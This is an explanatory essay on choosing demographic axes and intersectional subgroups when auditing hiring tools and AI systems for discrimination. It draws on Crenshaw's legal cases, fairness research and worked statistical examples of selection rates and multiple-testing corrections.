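In *Payne v. Travenol Laboratories, Inc.* (1982), Judge Jerre Williams, writing for the Fifth Circuit, upheld the exclusion of Black men from the class. The production line had two main jobs, assembler and material handler, and material handlers earned considerably more. Until 1968, Travenol had the state employment service send only men for material handler jobs and only women for assembler jobs. The women were challenging that practice, and the court reasoned that Black men needed a representative who did not want to prove a claim that might hurt them. A court would normally split such a class in two, but no Black man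 remained among the named plaintiffs to represent the men, and the Fifth Circuit held that the trial court had no duty to find one.

Comparing Black men with Black women reveals a sex gap in job assignments, while comparing Black workers with white workers reveals hiring discrimination against both Black men and Black women. The court let the gap in job assignments limit who could get a remedy for the hiring discrimination. Crenshaw cites the dissenting judge, who objected that the plaintiffs had already presented enough evidence to prove discrimination against Black men, which is a good sign that the plaintiffs could represent those men.

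The majority answered that an actual conflict at the start of the trial is reason enough, because a judgment binds people who never came to court. This argument is more serious than any in *DeGraffenreid*. Williams also told courts not to assume such a conflict in the abstract. If a Black woman argues that an employer favours white men over both women and Black people, nothing inherent prevents her from representing both. So *Payne* is the weakest of the three cases as an example of bad logic. The comparison mainly shows what Black men lost because of the ruling.

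It harmed the women less than *Moore* did, since they could still use plant-wide statistics on race discrimination. But they faced a similar choice. A Black woman could explain how race and sex combined in her case and risk losing the right to represent others, or she could leave the combination out.

Crenshaw sees that her criticisms may look inconsistent, because she faults one court for treating Black women like white women and others for treating them as too different. In response, she compares discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where an accident can involve cars from any direction, and sometimes from all of them. Black women may face the discrimination that white women face, the discrimination that Black men face, both together, or something specific to Black women. An analysis of a hiring tool therefore needs both single-axis and subgroup figures.

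### Why four groups were enough for the argument

Crenshaw argued against the assumption that separate analyses of race and sex catch all discrimination. One clear counterexample is enough to refute that assumption, and *DeGraffenreid* was one. Adding Latina women or several age bands would have produced more examples but not a stronger refutation. Crenshaw also did not need to estimate how often courts made the mistake, and she calls her own review of the cases "cursory".

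Crenshaw didn't need to show an interaction as defined by the formula given earlier, because the court's method would have missed the harm with or without one. Showing an interaction would require GM's figures for all four subgroups, and those for Black men are missing. If the separate penalties for race and sex were both large, they might have left almost no Black women working at GM without any extra penalty for the combination.

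The GM case was also unusually easy statistically, because the pattern was clear without a significance test. GM had no Black women in production before 1970, and all those working there at the time of the layoffs lost their jobs.

An auditor usually wants to support a different kind of claim, for example that a hiring tool treats no relevant subgroup much worse than the others. Four reassuring comparisons can't establish that, because the tool may treat a fifth subgroup much worse. Crenshaw's example supports Wang's principle that the purpose should determine the groups, but very few groups were enough for Crenshaw's purpose. As another illustration, Wang says that a single axis can be enough to show that a model people believed to be fair is discriminatory, but this too refutes a general claim with one case.

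### Where Crenshaw's groups came from

Crenshaw followed the plaintiffs in comparing these four groups, so it is also a little misleading to describe the groups as a sample she chose. The plaintiffs had lost jobs or missed promotions, and they had already said which combination of traits they thought was responsible. An auditor who starts with a spreadsheet of applicants has no plaintiffs to name the combination. Complaints from applicants may be the nearest equivalent, but people can complain only about treatment they know of, and a rejected applicant rarely sees how the tool scored anyone else.

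The article also considers class. Crenshaw argues that race cases tend to centre on Black people with advantages of sex or class, and sex cases on women with advantages of race and class. She also describes arriving at an exclusive club with a Black man after another Black man, who was a member, had invited them. The barrier turned out to be her sex, not their race, and she remarks in a footnote that one could easily add class.

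Elsewhere she imagines a basement full of people disadvantaged by race, sex, class, sexual preference, age or physical ability. They stand on one another's shoulders, with those who have every disadvantage at the bottom. Only the people at the top, who have a single disadvantage, can reach the hatch out. If each of those six axes had two groups, there would be 64 full combinations. Crenshaw makes no statistical comparisons among them and doesn't need to, because her point is about whom a one-axis remedy can reach.

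So Wang is right about the comparisons the legal argument relied on, but wrong about the scope of the article. The four subgroups didn't include everyone even in the workplaces in the lawsuits. At Hughes, 12 of the 91 supervisors in the table above belonged to none of them.

A better example for Wang might be Crenshaw's next major article on the subject, *Mapping the Margins* (1991), which examined violence against women of colour. She visited shelters for abused women in minority communities in Los Angeles and asked why the help they offered often failed. Race and sex were still central, but they did not fully explain what she found.

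Poverty mattered because many of the women had no job or money of their own, so a few nights of shelter did not enable them to leave for good. Immigration status mattered because of a 1986 law on marriage fraud. A woman who came to the United States to marry a citizen or permanent resident had to stay married for two years before she could apply for permanent residence, and many women stayed with violent husbands because they feared deportation. Congress created an exception for abused spouses in 1990, but it required evidence such as reports from police, doctors or social agencies, which a woman isolated at home might have no way to get.

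Language could keep a woman from getting help even after she had managed to leave. Crenshaw describes a shelter that refused a Spanish-speaking woman because she could not have taken part in its English-language support group.

Comparing only the four groups of 1989 would have missed most of this. They don't include a Latina or Asian immigrant whose right to stay depends on her husband, and comparing Black women with white women doesn't show what a shelter does when a caller speaks no English. Crenshaw found these axes by looking at where women tried to get help and what stopped them, not by working through every combination of traits.

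## How to choose axes and groups for a stated use

An auditor of a hiring tool or a chatbot can rarely investigate every harm in person, as Crenshaw did at the shelters, so they need another way to decide what to compare. Wang proposes context-tailored axis choice, which means analysing only the axes and groups that the auditor has a stated reason to include for that particular use.

She argues for the principle and works through one example, but she doesn't set out a full procedure. Three other papers supply the missing steps. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) goes through the decisions involved in measuring a system's performance group by group. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) shows how people can manipulate an audit by changing the list of axes after seeing the results. *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame* (Vethman,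 Smit and colleagues, 2025) collects advice on involving the people a system affects. Their combined advice gives eight steps.

| Step | Main source |
|---|---|
| 1. State the purpose of the analysis | Wang; Barocas and colleagues |
| 2. Name the decision and the harm | Barocas and colleagues on the decision; Wang on the harm |
| 3. List candidate axes from law, local history, research on the domain and affected people | Wang; Vethman and colleagues on affected people |
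| 4. Keep an axis only for a stated reason | Wang |
| 5. Choose the groups on each axis | Wang |
| 6. Add an intersectional subgroup only for a specific hypothesis | Wang |
| 7. Compare the list with the sample | Barocas and colleagues |
| 8. Record choices and exclusions before seeing results | Meding and Hagendorff |

### State the purpose

An analyst who wants to show that a supposedly fair model is unfair may need only one axis, and Wang adds that even a figure pooled across several axes can show this. Finding out whether a model breaks discrimination law requires a separate analysis along each axis that the law protects in that setting. An employer deciding whether to keep a tool may need to examine even more axes, because a serious disparity on any relevant axis could change the decision.

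Barocas and colleagues recommend that the analyst settle three further questions at this stage. Is the aim to show that a disparity exists, or to find its cause? Does the analysis concern particular people the system has already handled, or people in general, including future ones? Is it confirmatory or exploratory? A confirmatory analysis tests hypotheses stated in advance, while an exploratory one looks for patterns that a later study could test. They think confirmatory work is most feasible with a few salient groups, and that most well-known evaluations of this kind are exploratory.

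The number of subgroups an analysis can include depends on whether it is exploratory or confirmatory. An exploratory analysis can describe hundreds of subgroups, as long as nobody treats the gaps as established. In a confirmatory analysis, every added subgroup makes the test stricter for all the others.

Vethman and colleagues would start with an even earlier question, which is whether anyone should use AI for the task at all.

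### Name the decision and the harm

A system may make several decisions in a row, and an analyst who examines only the last one can miss people who dropped out earlier. Barocas and colleagues give the example of face identification, which works only on faces that another component has already detected. Testing it only on those faces misses everyone the detector failed to find. Similarly, selection rates among completed job applications leave out people who gave up because the form didn't work with their screen reader.

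An analysis needs to name the harm it is concerned with because harms differ by axis. Wang describes a benchmark that applies 16 stereotypes from the literature, such as the claim that women should not be in science and engineering, to every group. It therefore includes the same claim about Asians, which is close to the opposite of the usual stereotype. Another benchmark combines about 600 demographic groups with 26 sentence templates and a list of descriptors to produce more than 450,000 prompts. Multiplying subgroups helps build a large benchmark, but many of the combinations correspond to no harm that people actually suffer.

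Even on one axis, whether a gap is unfair depends on the decision. Wang discusses a test of language models that covers both going on a date and approving a loan. Most people would accept a preference about age or gender in dating but object to it in lending.

### List candidate axes

Wang suggests consulting the regulations for the field and the history of which groups have faced discrimination. Both depend on the country. Caste is an obvious candidate in India, and American racial categories may fit poorly elsewhere. Copying a list of groups from published research is risky for the same reason. She cites a survey of papers from a leading fairness conference, in which 84% used participants from Western countries and 63% used only Americans.

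The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, exposed in 2019, shows that a borrowed list of axes can omit relevant ones. Vethman and colleagues recount that the authorities unfairly targeted 26,000 families over alleged fraud, and that people with dual nationality were among the worst affected. They add that the Dutch welfare system had historically disregarded Black single mothers of Surinamese descent. An auditor who considered only race and sex would have left out nationality and single parenthood.

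Affected people may know of harms that appear in neither law nor research. To collect advice on involving them, Vethman and colleagues started with 268 conference papers that mention intersectionality. They kept the 63 that dealt with matters such as power and social context, extracted 206 recommendations and sorted these into five themes:

- collaboration with other disciplines
- reflection on whose perspectives the team lacks
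- shared control with affected communities
- analysis of who holds power over the system
- a critical attitude to data and metrics

The most practical advice for choosing axes is to invite communities before the project's goal is set, pay them for their time, and give them a safe way to raise concerns later. Another suggestion is to ask whether the women on an advisory panel, for example, are only the most privileged women.

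They discussed draft recommendations with 27 people at a Dutch research institute, one of whom asked, "There can be so many intersections. How do you check all of them?" The recommendations contain no rule for this, and the authors reply mainly that an intersectional approach requires adapting along the way. They also acknowledge that the participants were volunteers interested in the subject, and that affected communities have not yet evaluated the advice. The advice therefore shows what researchers recommend, but it is weaker evidence that the recommendations work.

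Analysts often start with whichever axes have labels. Wang points out how much this narrows the choice. First names can suggest race and gender but not disability, yet reviewers once asked her team to extend a name-based race analysis to disability. It's better to write the candidate list before looking at which columns the data contain.

### Keep an axis only for a stated reason

Wang asks for "clearly articulated reasons" why discrimination along an axis would be harmful. This test is useful when a benchmark covers both dating and lending, but it rules out very few axes in hiring, because unequal treatment by race, age, disability, religion or sexual orientation would be harmful in almost any job.

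The auditor of a hiring tool also needs to ask how this particular system could produce the harm. For example, a tool that reads graduation dates could disadvantage older applicants, and a timed test could disadvantage people who read slowly because of a disability. Not knowing how the system could cause harm along an axis is a weaker reason to drop that axis than knowing that it couldn't, since machine-learning systems can pick up patterns nobody expected.

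Missing data can also force an auditor to leave out an axis. The auditor should record this omission separately, because missing data is not evidence that the axis is irrelevant.

### The algebra tutor

Wang illustrates her approach with an English-language chatbot that tutors students in an introductory algebra course. She keeps four axes, each for a different reason.

| Axis | Concern |
|---|---|
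| Gender | The tutoring should stay the same whatever the student's gender, and whatever the gender of the people in the word problems |
| Race | Students of different races should get equal treatment, but problems suited to a student's culture and language can help them learn |
| Age | Adolescents need material suitable for school, and adult learners should not be treated like children |
| Learning ability | This is probably the most relevant axis, and education researchers have studied it extensively |

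She suggests that the analyst may drop sexual orientation and marital status because they are not especially relevant. She would then add intersections only where a specific hypothesis supports them.

Suppose the analyst uses three categories of gender, seven of race, two of age and three of learning ability, and that the two dropped axes have two groups each. All six axes would give 504 full combinations, and dropping two leaves 126. If the analyst has no hypothesis about any combination, the rule about intersections leaves only the 15 single-axis groups. In this example, the rule shrinks the list by a larger factor than dropping the two axes does.

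A plausible hypothesis could justify adding one combination back to the analysis. The chatbot might use a tone meant for children when it simplifies explanations for students who struggle. Adults who learn easily would never see that tone, and children might not mind it, so the harm would fall on adults with learning difficulties.

The example also shows why one metric can't work for every axis. An audit that required identical word problems for all students would count helpful adaptation to a student's language as unfair.

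The exclusions are more debatable. A tutor that writes word problems about families might mention only married couples of a man and a woman, or respond badly when a student mentions having two mothers. Either would be a reason to restore sexual orientation as an axis. Wang says her four axes are illustrative and not exhaustive. She reports no data from a real tutor, so the case demonstrates a way of reasoning but doesn't test whether it finds the harms that matter.

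### Choose the groups on each axis

The boundaries between groups also need reasons. Wang criticises the language-model test mentioned above for using ages from 20 to 100 in steps of ten and then comparing people over 60 with younger people. The main US law on age discrimination at work protects people from age 40, so 40 is a better-justified boundary for an employment audit.

Comparing groups split at a legal boundary can still miss a harm. In an invented example, a hiring tool selects 20% of applicants under 40 and treats older applicants as follows.

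| Age | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 49 | 2,400 | 528 | 22% |
| 50 to 59 | 1,200 | 240 | 20% |
| 60 and over | 400 | 32 | 8% |
| All aged 40 and over | 4,000 | 800 | 20% |

Comparing the two legal groups shows perfect parity, even though applicants over 60 have less than half the usual chance. The employer should test the legal boundary if the purpose is legal, and add a group aged 60 and over if it has reason to expect harm concentrated in that group.

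Some people fall outside the usual categories. By Wang's figures, dividing Americans into Black and white leaves out 11% of the population, and dividing them into men and women leaves out 1 to 2%. An analyst can put multiracial people in a group of their own or count them in each racial group they belong to. Counting them in each group may be informative, but the groups then overlap and their sizes add up to more than the number of people. Counting non-binary people as both men and women could be harmful, because it contradicts what being non-binary means.

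Disability has the opposite problem. Almost everyone fits into "disabled" or "not disabled", but the disabled group is extremely varied. If a tool with a timed test selects 10% of 100 dyslexic applicants and 20% of 900 applicants with other disabilities, the rate for all disabled applicants is 19%. A sample of 1,000 is too small to distinguish that from the 20% rate for everyone else. Wang recommends interviews to find such differences, and the analyst can then split the group.

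### What experiments on census data found

By 2022, researchers had rarely tested fairness algorithms at this level of detail. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky, 2022) reviews 26 widely cited papers that proposed such algorithms. Only 16 of the algorithms could handle more than two groups, and only 7 of those papers reported results on more than one axis.

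They then tested a small neural network and five fairness algorithms on 2018 US Census records from California. The models predicted outcomes such as income and whether a person travelled more than 20 minutes to work. They repeated each run five times with different splits of the data.

In one experiment, researchers trained models on data that treated people whom the census once counted as "Asian or Pacific Islander" as one group, as two groups (Asian, and Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander), or as more than ten, such as Hmong and Cambodian. They always measured fairness by the largest gap in true positive rates across the finest groups. Training on the finest labels often didn't work best, even though those were the groups in the test. On the travel-time task, the smallest gap, about 3 percentage points, came from an algorithm trained with two groups. The researchers suggest that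 models may overfit small groups by learning chance patterns in the few examples available, or that some groups are similar enough to benefit from sharing data.

A second experiment compared three ways of treating people who chose "Other" as their race: keeping them separate, reassigning each person to the racial group of the most similar person in the data, or ignoring them during training. Keeping them separate made sense because 97% of people who chose "Other" in the 2000 census also identified as Hispanic. This treatment was often best for predicting employment. No treatment was consistently best for predicting income, and two of the algorithms did better with reassignment. Knowing the history of a category therefore helped, but it didn't reliably predict which treatment would work.

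In the third experiment, the researchers checked whether a model could learn about Black women from other people's data. They trained the neural network on one subgroup at a time, with equal sample sizes, and tested each version on Black women. The table gives accuracy as AUC, which measures how well a model ranks people. An AUC of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect.

| Task | Trained on Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
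|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 75 ± 2 | 77 ± 2 | 75 ± 1 | 76 ± 1 |
| Public health coverage | 74 ± 1 | 71 ± 1 | 73 ± 2 | 72 ± 2 |
| Travel time | 67 ± 2 | 63 ± 2 | 64 ± 2 | 59 ± 1 |

For income, the training group made little difference. For health coverage and travel time, training on Black women gave the best results. Training on the best mixture of white women and Black men worked nearly as well as training on data that included Black women for health coverage, but not for travel time. This suggests that some patterns were specific to Black women, though the researchers call these results somewhat noisy.

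They conclude that data from groups that share a trait with a subgroup can sometimes make up for a shortage of data on that subgroup, but only if researchers first check that the groups resemble each other on the task. They are warier of generating artificial examples to fill out a small group, and say that with images of faces, the results can feel like blackface.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the networks were small and the data came from one state. The experiment with Asian and Pacific Islander groups also excluded any group with fewer than 300 people, so it can't show how to handle a subgroup of 20.

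In 2022, Wang and colleagues recommended using the finest possible groups for evaluation, as opposed to training, with error bars for the small ones. Three years later, Wang recommended a shorter list, which conflicts with that advice. An auditor can mostly reconcile the two by describing many subgroups in exploratory work and formally testing only a few in confirmatory work. Some conflict remains because the 2022 paper set aside the problem of noisy measurements in small groups.

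### When merging groups is defensible

Merging groups makes samples larger but can make the results meaningless. The UK government blog post *Making ethnicity data more coherent and comparable* (Data in government, 2019) reports that 74% of people in the Indian ethnic group were employed in 2017, compared with 55% of people in the Pakistani and Bangladeshi group. If the two groups were the same size, a combined "South Asian" rate would be 64.5%, which is 9.5 percentage points away from the actual rate for each group.

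Merging a small group with a much larger one can hide the small group's result. Suppose a tool selects 120 of 600 Asian applicants (20%) and 2 of 30 Pacific Islander applicants (7%). The merged rate is 19.4%, close to the rate for Asian applicants alone.

Wang and colleagues accept merging a small group with a similar larger one for training, but urge extreme caution about any reassignment of people's identities. They particularly object to an algorithm doing this without human oversight, since it might assign a non-binary person to a gender they reject. They note that a combined category such as "gender minority" can be legitimate when people use it to build alliances. Racial categories need similar scrutiny. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) observes that fairness researchers often adopt them with little attention to their history or suitability.

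In an audit, merging two groups is easiest to justify when the analyst expects both to suffer the same harm through the same mechanism, and when their members recognise the combined category. A small sample explains the wish to merge, but it isn't evidence that the groups are alike. The analyst should decide whether to merge before seeing the rates, since merging can otherwise hide an inconvenient result, and should still publish the separate figures where privacy allows.

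Another way to get a large enough sample is to pool several years of data, as Data in government describes. *Aggregating ethnicity data to improve data quality* (2023), a UK government report, also considers combining geographical areas. An employer can pool years only if the tool and the jobs stayed much the same. If numbers are too small to publish, the Scottish Government's *Data collection and publication* advises keeping the category in the table, withholding the figure and explaining why. The publisher must also ensure readers can't recover the figure by subtracting the others from the total.

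### Add an intersection only for a specific hypothesis

A useful hypothesis specifies a harm and why it would affect the combined group more than the separate groups would suggest. "Black women may do worse" is too vague, because it would also be true if separate penalties for race and sex added together. "The tool was trained on past hires, and almost all the women among them were white" is better, because it gives a reason to expect a problem particular to Black women.

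This rule limits the number of tests, but it can only find harms that someone has thought of. One alternative is to keep every subgroup but make fewer comparisons between them. *Judiciously Reducing Sub-group Comparisons for Learning Intersectional Fair Representations* (Rus, Yates and de Rijke, 2026) does this when training systems that rank people. Its methods alter the training data so that the resulting ranking treats subgroups more equally.

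Four binary axes produce 16 subgroups and 120 pairs to compare. Comparing every other subgroup with one control group, either the most or the least advantaged, takes 15 comparisons. Comparing only two opposite extremes, such as European men and non-European women, takes one. If an extreme subgroup is too small, researchers can substitute a larger pair that still differs on every axis.

They tested these shortcuts on criminal-justice, recruitment and health data. The health data covered 10,766 Americans, whom they grouped by age, gender and race. The most disadvantaged subgroup originally held 1% of the top 100 places. One training method raised this to 4% with all pairs, 6% with the two extremes and 9% with the larger substitutes. However, the score for agreement with the original ranking, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.75 before the intervention to 0.48 with the extremes and 0.72 with the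 substitutes. With a second training method, using only the extremes cut computing time from 3,609 to 98 seconds but left the subgroup with about 2% of the places.

The substitutes could also fail to help the most disadvantaged subgroup. In the criminal-justice data, the first method reduced that subgroup's share from 10% to 9%. In simulations with four axes, the second method failed to increase the subgroup's share even with the true extremes.

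These shortcuts work best when disadvantages accumulate, so that the worst-off subgroup is the one with every disadvantaged trait. The simulations assumed this pattern. In the gerrymandered classifier described earlier, the extremes are Black women and white men, and the classifier rejects everyone in both groups, so comparing them would show no gap. The method of Rus and colleagues therefore saves computation once someone has chosen the axes, but an auditor can't use it to determine which axes or subgroups matter.

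Reporting only the largest gap can also hide what happens to the other groups. Wang and colleagues point out that true positive rates of 10%, 20% and 80% produce the same largest gap as 10%, 60% and 80%. In their income data, one algorithm cut the largest gap from 13.9 to 2.8 points but tended to rank the group with the fewest high earners below the group with the most. They recommend choosing comparisons for their social meaning, such as working-class women with working-class men, instead of comparing the groups with the highest and lowest scores.

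### Compare the list with the sample

Barocas and colleagues say that a confirmatory evaluation meant to apply to future users needs roughly balanced data, with enough people in each group of interest. If a group is too small, the analyst can collect more data, pool years, or describe the group without testing it. Dropping the group from the report would hide that the audit couldn't assess it.

Splitting the data by other factors also leaves fewer people in each cell. If a tool screens for three jobs with different selection rates, a gap between men and women may partly reflect which jobs they applied for, but checking each job separately triples the number of cells. Barocas and colleagues suggest using statistical models to account for such factors when the groups differ on them. Restricting the analysis to one job is simpler, but would miss a disparity that occurs only in the others.

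### Record the choices before seeing results

Meding and Hagendorff use the term "fairness hacking" for changing the axes or the metric until the result looks right. They simulated 100 people with 1,000 random yes-or-no traits and an algorithm with no built-in bias. With tests at the 5% level, about 50 of the traits should show a significant gap by chance. A critic could report one of these gaps as proof of bias, and a vendor could report traits with no gap as proof of fairness.

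A longer list can also hide a disparity, because correcting for more tests widens each confidence interval. In US health-survey data with 134 binary traits, the same researchers found that a model's error rates differed by 6.4 points between two racial groups, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.1. After a correction for 134 tests, the interval ran from −0.4 to 13.1, so the gap was no longer significant. With a correction for only ten tests, it would run from about 1.1 to 11.7, and the gap would remain significant. A vendor could therefore add irrelevant axes on purpose, to look thorough while protecting the system from criticism.

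The number of axes also affects summary scores. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that measured fairness gets worse as more attributes define the groups. This is partly arithmetic, because splitting groups can raise the size-weighted variance between them but never lower it. Audits that use different numbers of axes are therefore hard to compare.

To prevent such manipulation, Meding and Hagendorff recommend choosing the axes from hypotheses, principles and regulations before analysing the data, and correcting for the number of tests. They also want researchers to preregister their plans and label any later additions as exploratory. Labelling additions this way allows the adaptation that Vethman and colleagues want. If an affected person raises a new concern after the results are in, the auditor can investigate it, as long as the report gives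 the date and reason for the addition.

### The steps applied to 10,000 applicants

The employer in the earlier example has a tool that selects 20% of 10,000 applicants. Sex, race or ethnicity, and four binary axes gave 224 full combinations, or 1,943 when partial combinations are included.

Suppose the employer is deciding whether to use the tool again next year. The decision under review is whether an applicant gets an interview, and the harm is losing an interview for reasons unrelated to the job. The tool, which was trained on the firm's past hires, reads CVs and gives a timed test. After looking at the law, its own records and complaints from applicants, the employer writes the following plan. The details and some group sizes are invented.

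| Axis or subgroup | Applicants | Stated reason | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 5,000 women, 5,000 men | Men dominate past hires | One test |
| Race or ethnicity | Seven groups, from 30 to 6,000 people | The firm's past hiring was racially uneven | Test six groups, describe the group of 30 |
| Age | 4,000 aged 40 and over | The tool reads graduation dates | One test, plus a description by ten-year band |
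| Disability | 1,000, of whom 200 asked for extra time | The test is timed | Test all disabled applicants and those who asked for extra time |
| Black women | 600 | Most women among past hires were white, and most Black employees were men | One test |
| Women aged 40 and over | 2,000 | The tool may penalise long career breaks for childcare | One test |
| Citizenship | Not given to the tool | The employer knows of no route to harm | Leave out, and reconsider if complaints arise |
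| Sexual orientation | Not recorded | Harm is possible, but there are no data | Leave out and report as untested |

The employer recorded sex in only two categories, so the plan should also say that it can't assess how the tool treats non-binary applicants. The formal tests exclude the group of 30 because even two selections, a third of the expected six, wouldn't be significant evidence of a shortfall.

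The benefit of limiting the plan to 12 tests is clearest for the 100 Native American applicants. If the tool halved their selection rate to 10%, a single test would detect the drop about 70% of the time. Correcting for 12 tests lowers that to 32%, and correcting for all 1,943 full and partial combinations lowers it to about 2%. Even with only 12 tests, the analysis would often miss a large disparity in a group of 100.

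For Black women, the corrected test would flag an observed selection rate of about 15% or less. It is harder to show that the harm is specific to the combination of race and sex. With 600 Black women, 600 Black men, 3,000 white women and 3,000 white men, the interaction figure would have to reach about 7 points to be significant under the same correction.

The employer can still publish rates and intervals for all 56 combinations of sex, race, age and disability as an exploratory table. Suppose the table shows that the tool selected none of the 24 disabled Black men aged 40 and over. If their true selection rate were 20%, that would happen about 0.5% of the time. But across 56 subgroups, the chance of at least one result that unlikely could be nearly one in four. The employer should therefore add this subgroup to next year's tests. In the meantime, it can ask those applicants what happened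 and read their applications by hand, neither of which requires a larger sample.

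## What courts allow when a claim combines several grounds

The plan above tests two intersectional subgroups, Black women and women aged 40 and over. US appeals courts have accepted discrimination claims about both, although the trial judge in *DeGraffenreid* refused to recognise Black women as a class in 1976. Even when courts have accepted such claims, plaintiffs have seldom won. In two recent cases they lost partly because their statistics compared the wrong people or lacked basic totals.

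### Jefferies and "sex-plus" claims

The Fifth Circuit took the opposite view to *DeGraffenreid* in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980). According to *Diversity and Discrimination* (Kotkin, 2009), Jefferies was a Black woman who applied for one of two field representative jobs at a nonprofit. The employer gave one job to a white woman and the other to a Black man, and later fired Jefferies for showing a confidential personnel document to a board member.

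The trial court considered race and sex separately and found neither kind of discrimination. The Fifth Circuit agreed about race, because a Black man had received the promotion. But it held that Black women were also a distinct class. Otherwise an employer could answer every complaint from a Black woman by pointing to the Black men and white women it had promoted.

The two appointments match the gerrymandered classifier's decisions, but they are far too few to show a pattern. The ruling allowed Jefferies to make the argument, but she still needed evidence to support it.

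The Fifth Circuit based its reasoning on "sex-plus" cases, in which an employer treats women badly only if they have some further trait. The first was *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971). The company refused to consider women with preschool children for a job but accepted men who had them. Women were 70 to 75% of the applicants and 75 to 80% of those hired, so comparing all women with all men would have shown no harm to women. The Supreme Court held that the company could not have one policy for mothers and another for fathers. The Fifth Circuit reasoned that if employers can't single out mothers or married women, they can't single out Black women either.

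Judge Randall, a member of the *Jefferies* panel, did not join that part of the opinion. None of the earlier cases had combined two traits that Title VII protects, and she wanted the trial court to develop the facts first. The judge who coined "sex-plus" had written that the "plus" could not be another protected trait.

Jefferies lost anyway. The trial court believed the employer's evidence that she was less qualified than the Black man who got the job, and the Fifth Circuit affirmed in 1982.

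### The attempt to stop at two traits

In *Judge v. Marsh* (1986), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia again worried about endless subgroups. Rosabelle Judge, a Black woman who worked on equal employment for the US Army in Germany, had failed to get several promotions. Judge Thomas Hogan agreed that an employer could violate Title VII by acting against Black women as a group. But he warned that recognizing these claims turned employment discrimination into a "many-headed Hydra", with a protected subgroup for every combination of Title VII's five grounds. He therefore limited such claims to decisions based on one protected trait and directed at people who share a second.

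If each of those five grounds had two groups, there would be 242 groups and subgroups. The limit, which Kotkin calls arbitrary, would leave 10 single groups and 40 pairs. But the court was considering only one pair, and the limit did not affect the outcome.

The case failed on its evidence. Judge named four jobs she did not get in 1978 and 1979. As in *Jefferies*, they had gone to Black men and white women, two to each group. But the Army showed that she had a C for one required skill, and that none of the eight employees with a C or lower for that skill had received the rating needed for promotion. She also offered statistics on Black women in senior grades, but the Army's expert found no statistically significant difference, and Hogan gave the figures little weight because the samples were small.

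In the Ninth Circuit case *Lam v. University of Hawai'i* (1994), Maivan Lam, a woman of Vietnamese descent who had applied to direct a law school programme, alleged discrimination by race, sex and national origin. Kotkin reads the ruling as accepting a combination of three traits. But the sentence that Mayeri (2015) quotes from it in *Intersectionality and Title VII* refers only to cases where "two bases for discrimination exist". *Lam* therefore supports rejecting separate analyses of race and sex more clearly than it supports combining three grounds.

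The trial court had counted it in the university's favour that the hiring committee also recommended an Asian man and a white woman. The appeals court held that good treatment of Asian men or white women could not defeat Lam's claim, because Asian women face stereotypes that neither group shares. It left open the possibility that bad treatment of either group might help to prove the claim.

Lam also won a second appeal to the Ninth Circuit, *Lam v. University of Hawaii* (1998), over testimony that the trial judge had excluded. A female professor would have described male colleagues' remarks about women, including a suggestion that the two women on the faculty bring food to a gathering. Kotkin says the appeals court considered this enough to require a trial, even though the remarks were not about Lam. The Tenth Circuit had taken a similarly broad view in *Hicks v. Gates Rubber* (1987), when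 it allowed a Black security guard to combine evidence of racist and sexist harassment. When a subgroup is too small for statistics, such evidence may be the only way to prove discrimination.

### Comparing older women with older men

Title VII does not cover age, which has its own statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. In *Frappied v. Affinity Gaming Black Hawk, LLC* (2020), the Tenth Circuit had to decide whether older women could still bring a combined claim under Title VII. A company had bought a casino, laid off many of its workers in January 2013 and advertised 59 open positions. Eight women and one man, all aged 40 or over, sued.

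The court held that the women could bring a sex discrimination claim that used age to define the comparison group. They had to show that they were treated worse than older men. An earlier Tenth Circuit ruling had explained the idea by comparing married women with married men. Because both groups are married, sex is the only difference left in the comparison.

For a disparate impact claim, that gives an analyst four steps:

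1. Identify the neutral practice that may cause the harm, such as a test or a layoff criterion.
2. Keep only the people who share the added trait, here workers aged 40 or over.
3. Compare the outcomes of women and men among them.
4. Test whether the gap is larger than chance would readily explain.

The appeals court revived the women's impact claim without checking any such calculation. The trial court had dismissed the claim only because it thought Title VII did not allow it, and the casino's owner had raised no other objection.

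The women also claimed disparate treatment, or intentional discrimination, and for that claim the court did examine their statistics. The women reported a p-value of 0.012, but their test included younger workers, so the result could have reflected sex, age or both. If an employer fired everyone over 40, a test like this could show that older women did worse than the workforce as a whole, even though sex played no part.

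The complaint's own figures allow the right comparison, although they contradict each other about how many older women lost their jobs.

| Comparison | First group laid off | Second group laid off | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older women and older men, first count | 16 of 22 (73%) | 10 of 18 (56%) | 0.21 |
| Older women and older men, second count | 19 of 25 (76%) | 10 of 18 (56%) | 0.14 |
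| Workers 40 and over and younger workers | 29 of 43 (67%) | 31 of 63 (49%) | 0.048 |

The plaintiffs supplied the last p-value. The other two come from applying the same test, Fisher's exact test, to the figures in the complaint.

On the first count, the sex gap among older workers is 17 points and the age gap is 18 points. But the sex comparison involves 40 people and the age comparison 106, and only the age gap passes the 5% threshold. Since 10 of the 18 older men were laid off, the sex gap would have passed only if the casino had laid off at least 19 of the 22 older women.

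The court dismissed the disparate treatment claim but let the disparate impact claim for older workers as a whole go ahead, partly because of the p-value of 0.048. That result was marginal, since a two-sided test on the same figures would not be significant at the 5% level.

The court also misread the first p-value, 0.012, as a 98.8% chance that the layoffs were not random. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme *if* the layoffs were random, not the chance that they were random. An expert witness should explain the difference, because the court's reading makes the evidence sound much stronger than it is.

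### What the legal comparison measures

The comparison in *Frappied* doesn't test for a harm specific to the combination. At the first firm in the opening hiring table, a sex-plus claim modelled on *Frappied* would use the 15-point gap between Black women and Black men. White women trail white men by the same amount, so the interaction is zero. This doesn't undermine the claim, and only means that the plaintiffs could also have brought an ordinary sex discrimination claim.

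An impact ratio can also use the wrong comparison group. The ratio of 0.58 for Black women at that firm compares them with white men, so it mixes the effects of race and sex. Their ratio relative to Black men is 0.70. Similarly, the employer with 10,000 applicants should compare its 2,000 women aged 40 and over with the 2,000 men in that age range, not with the other 8,000 applicants.

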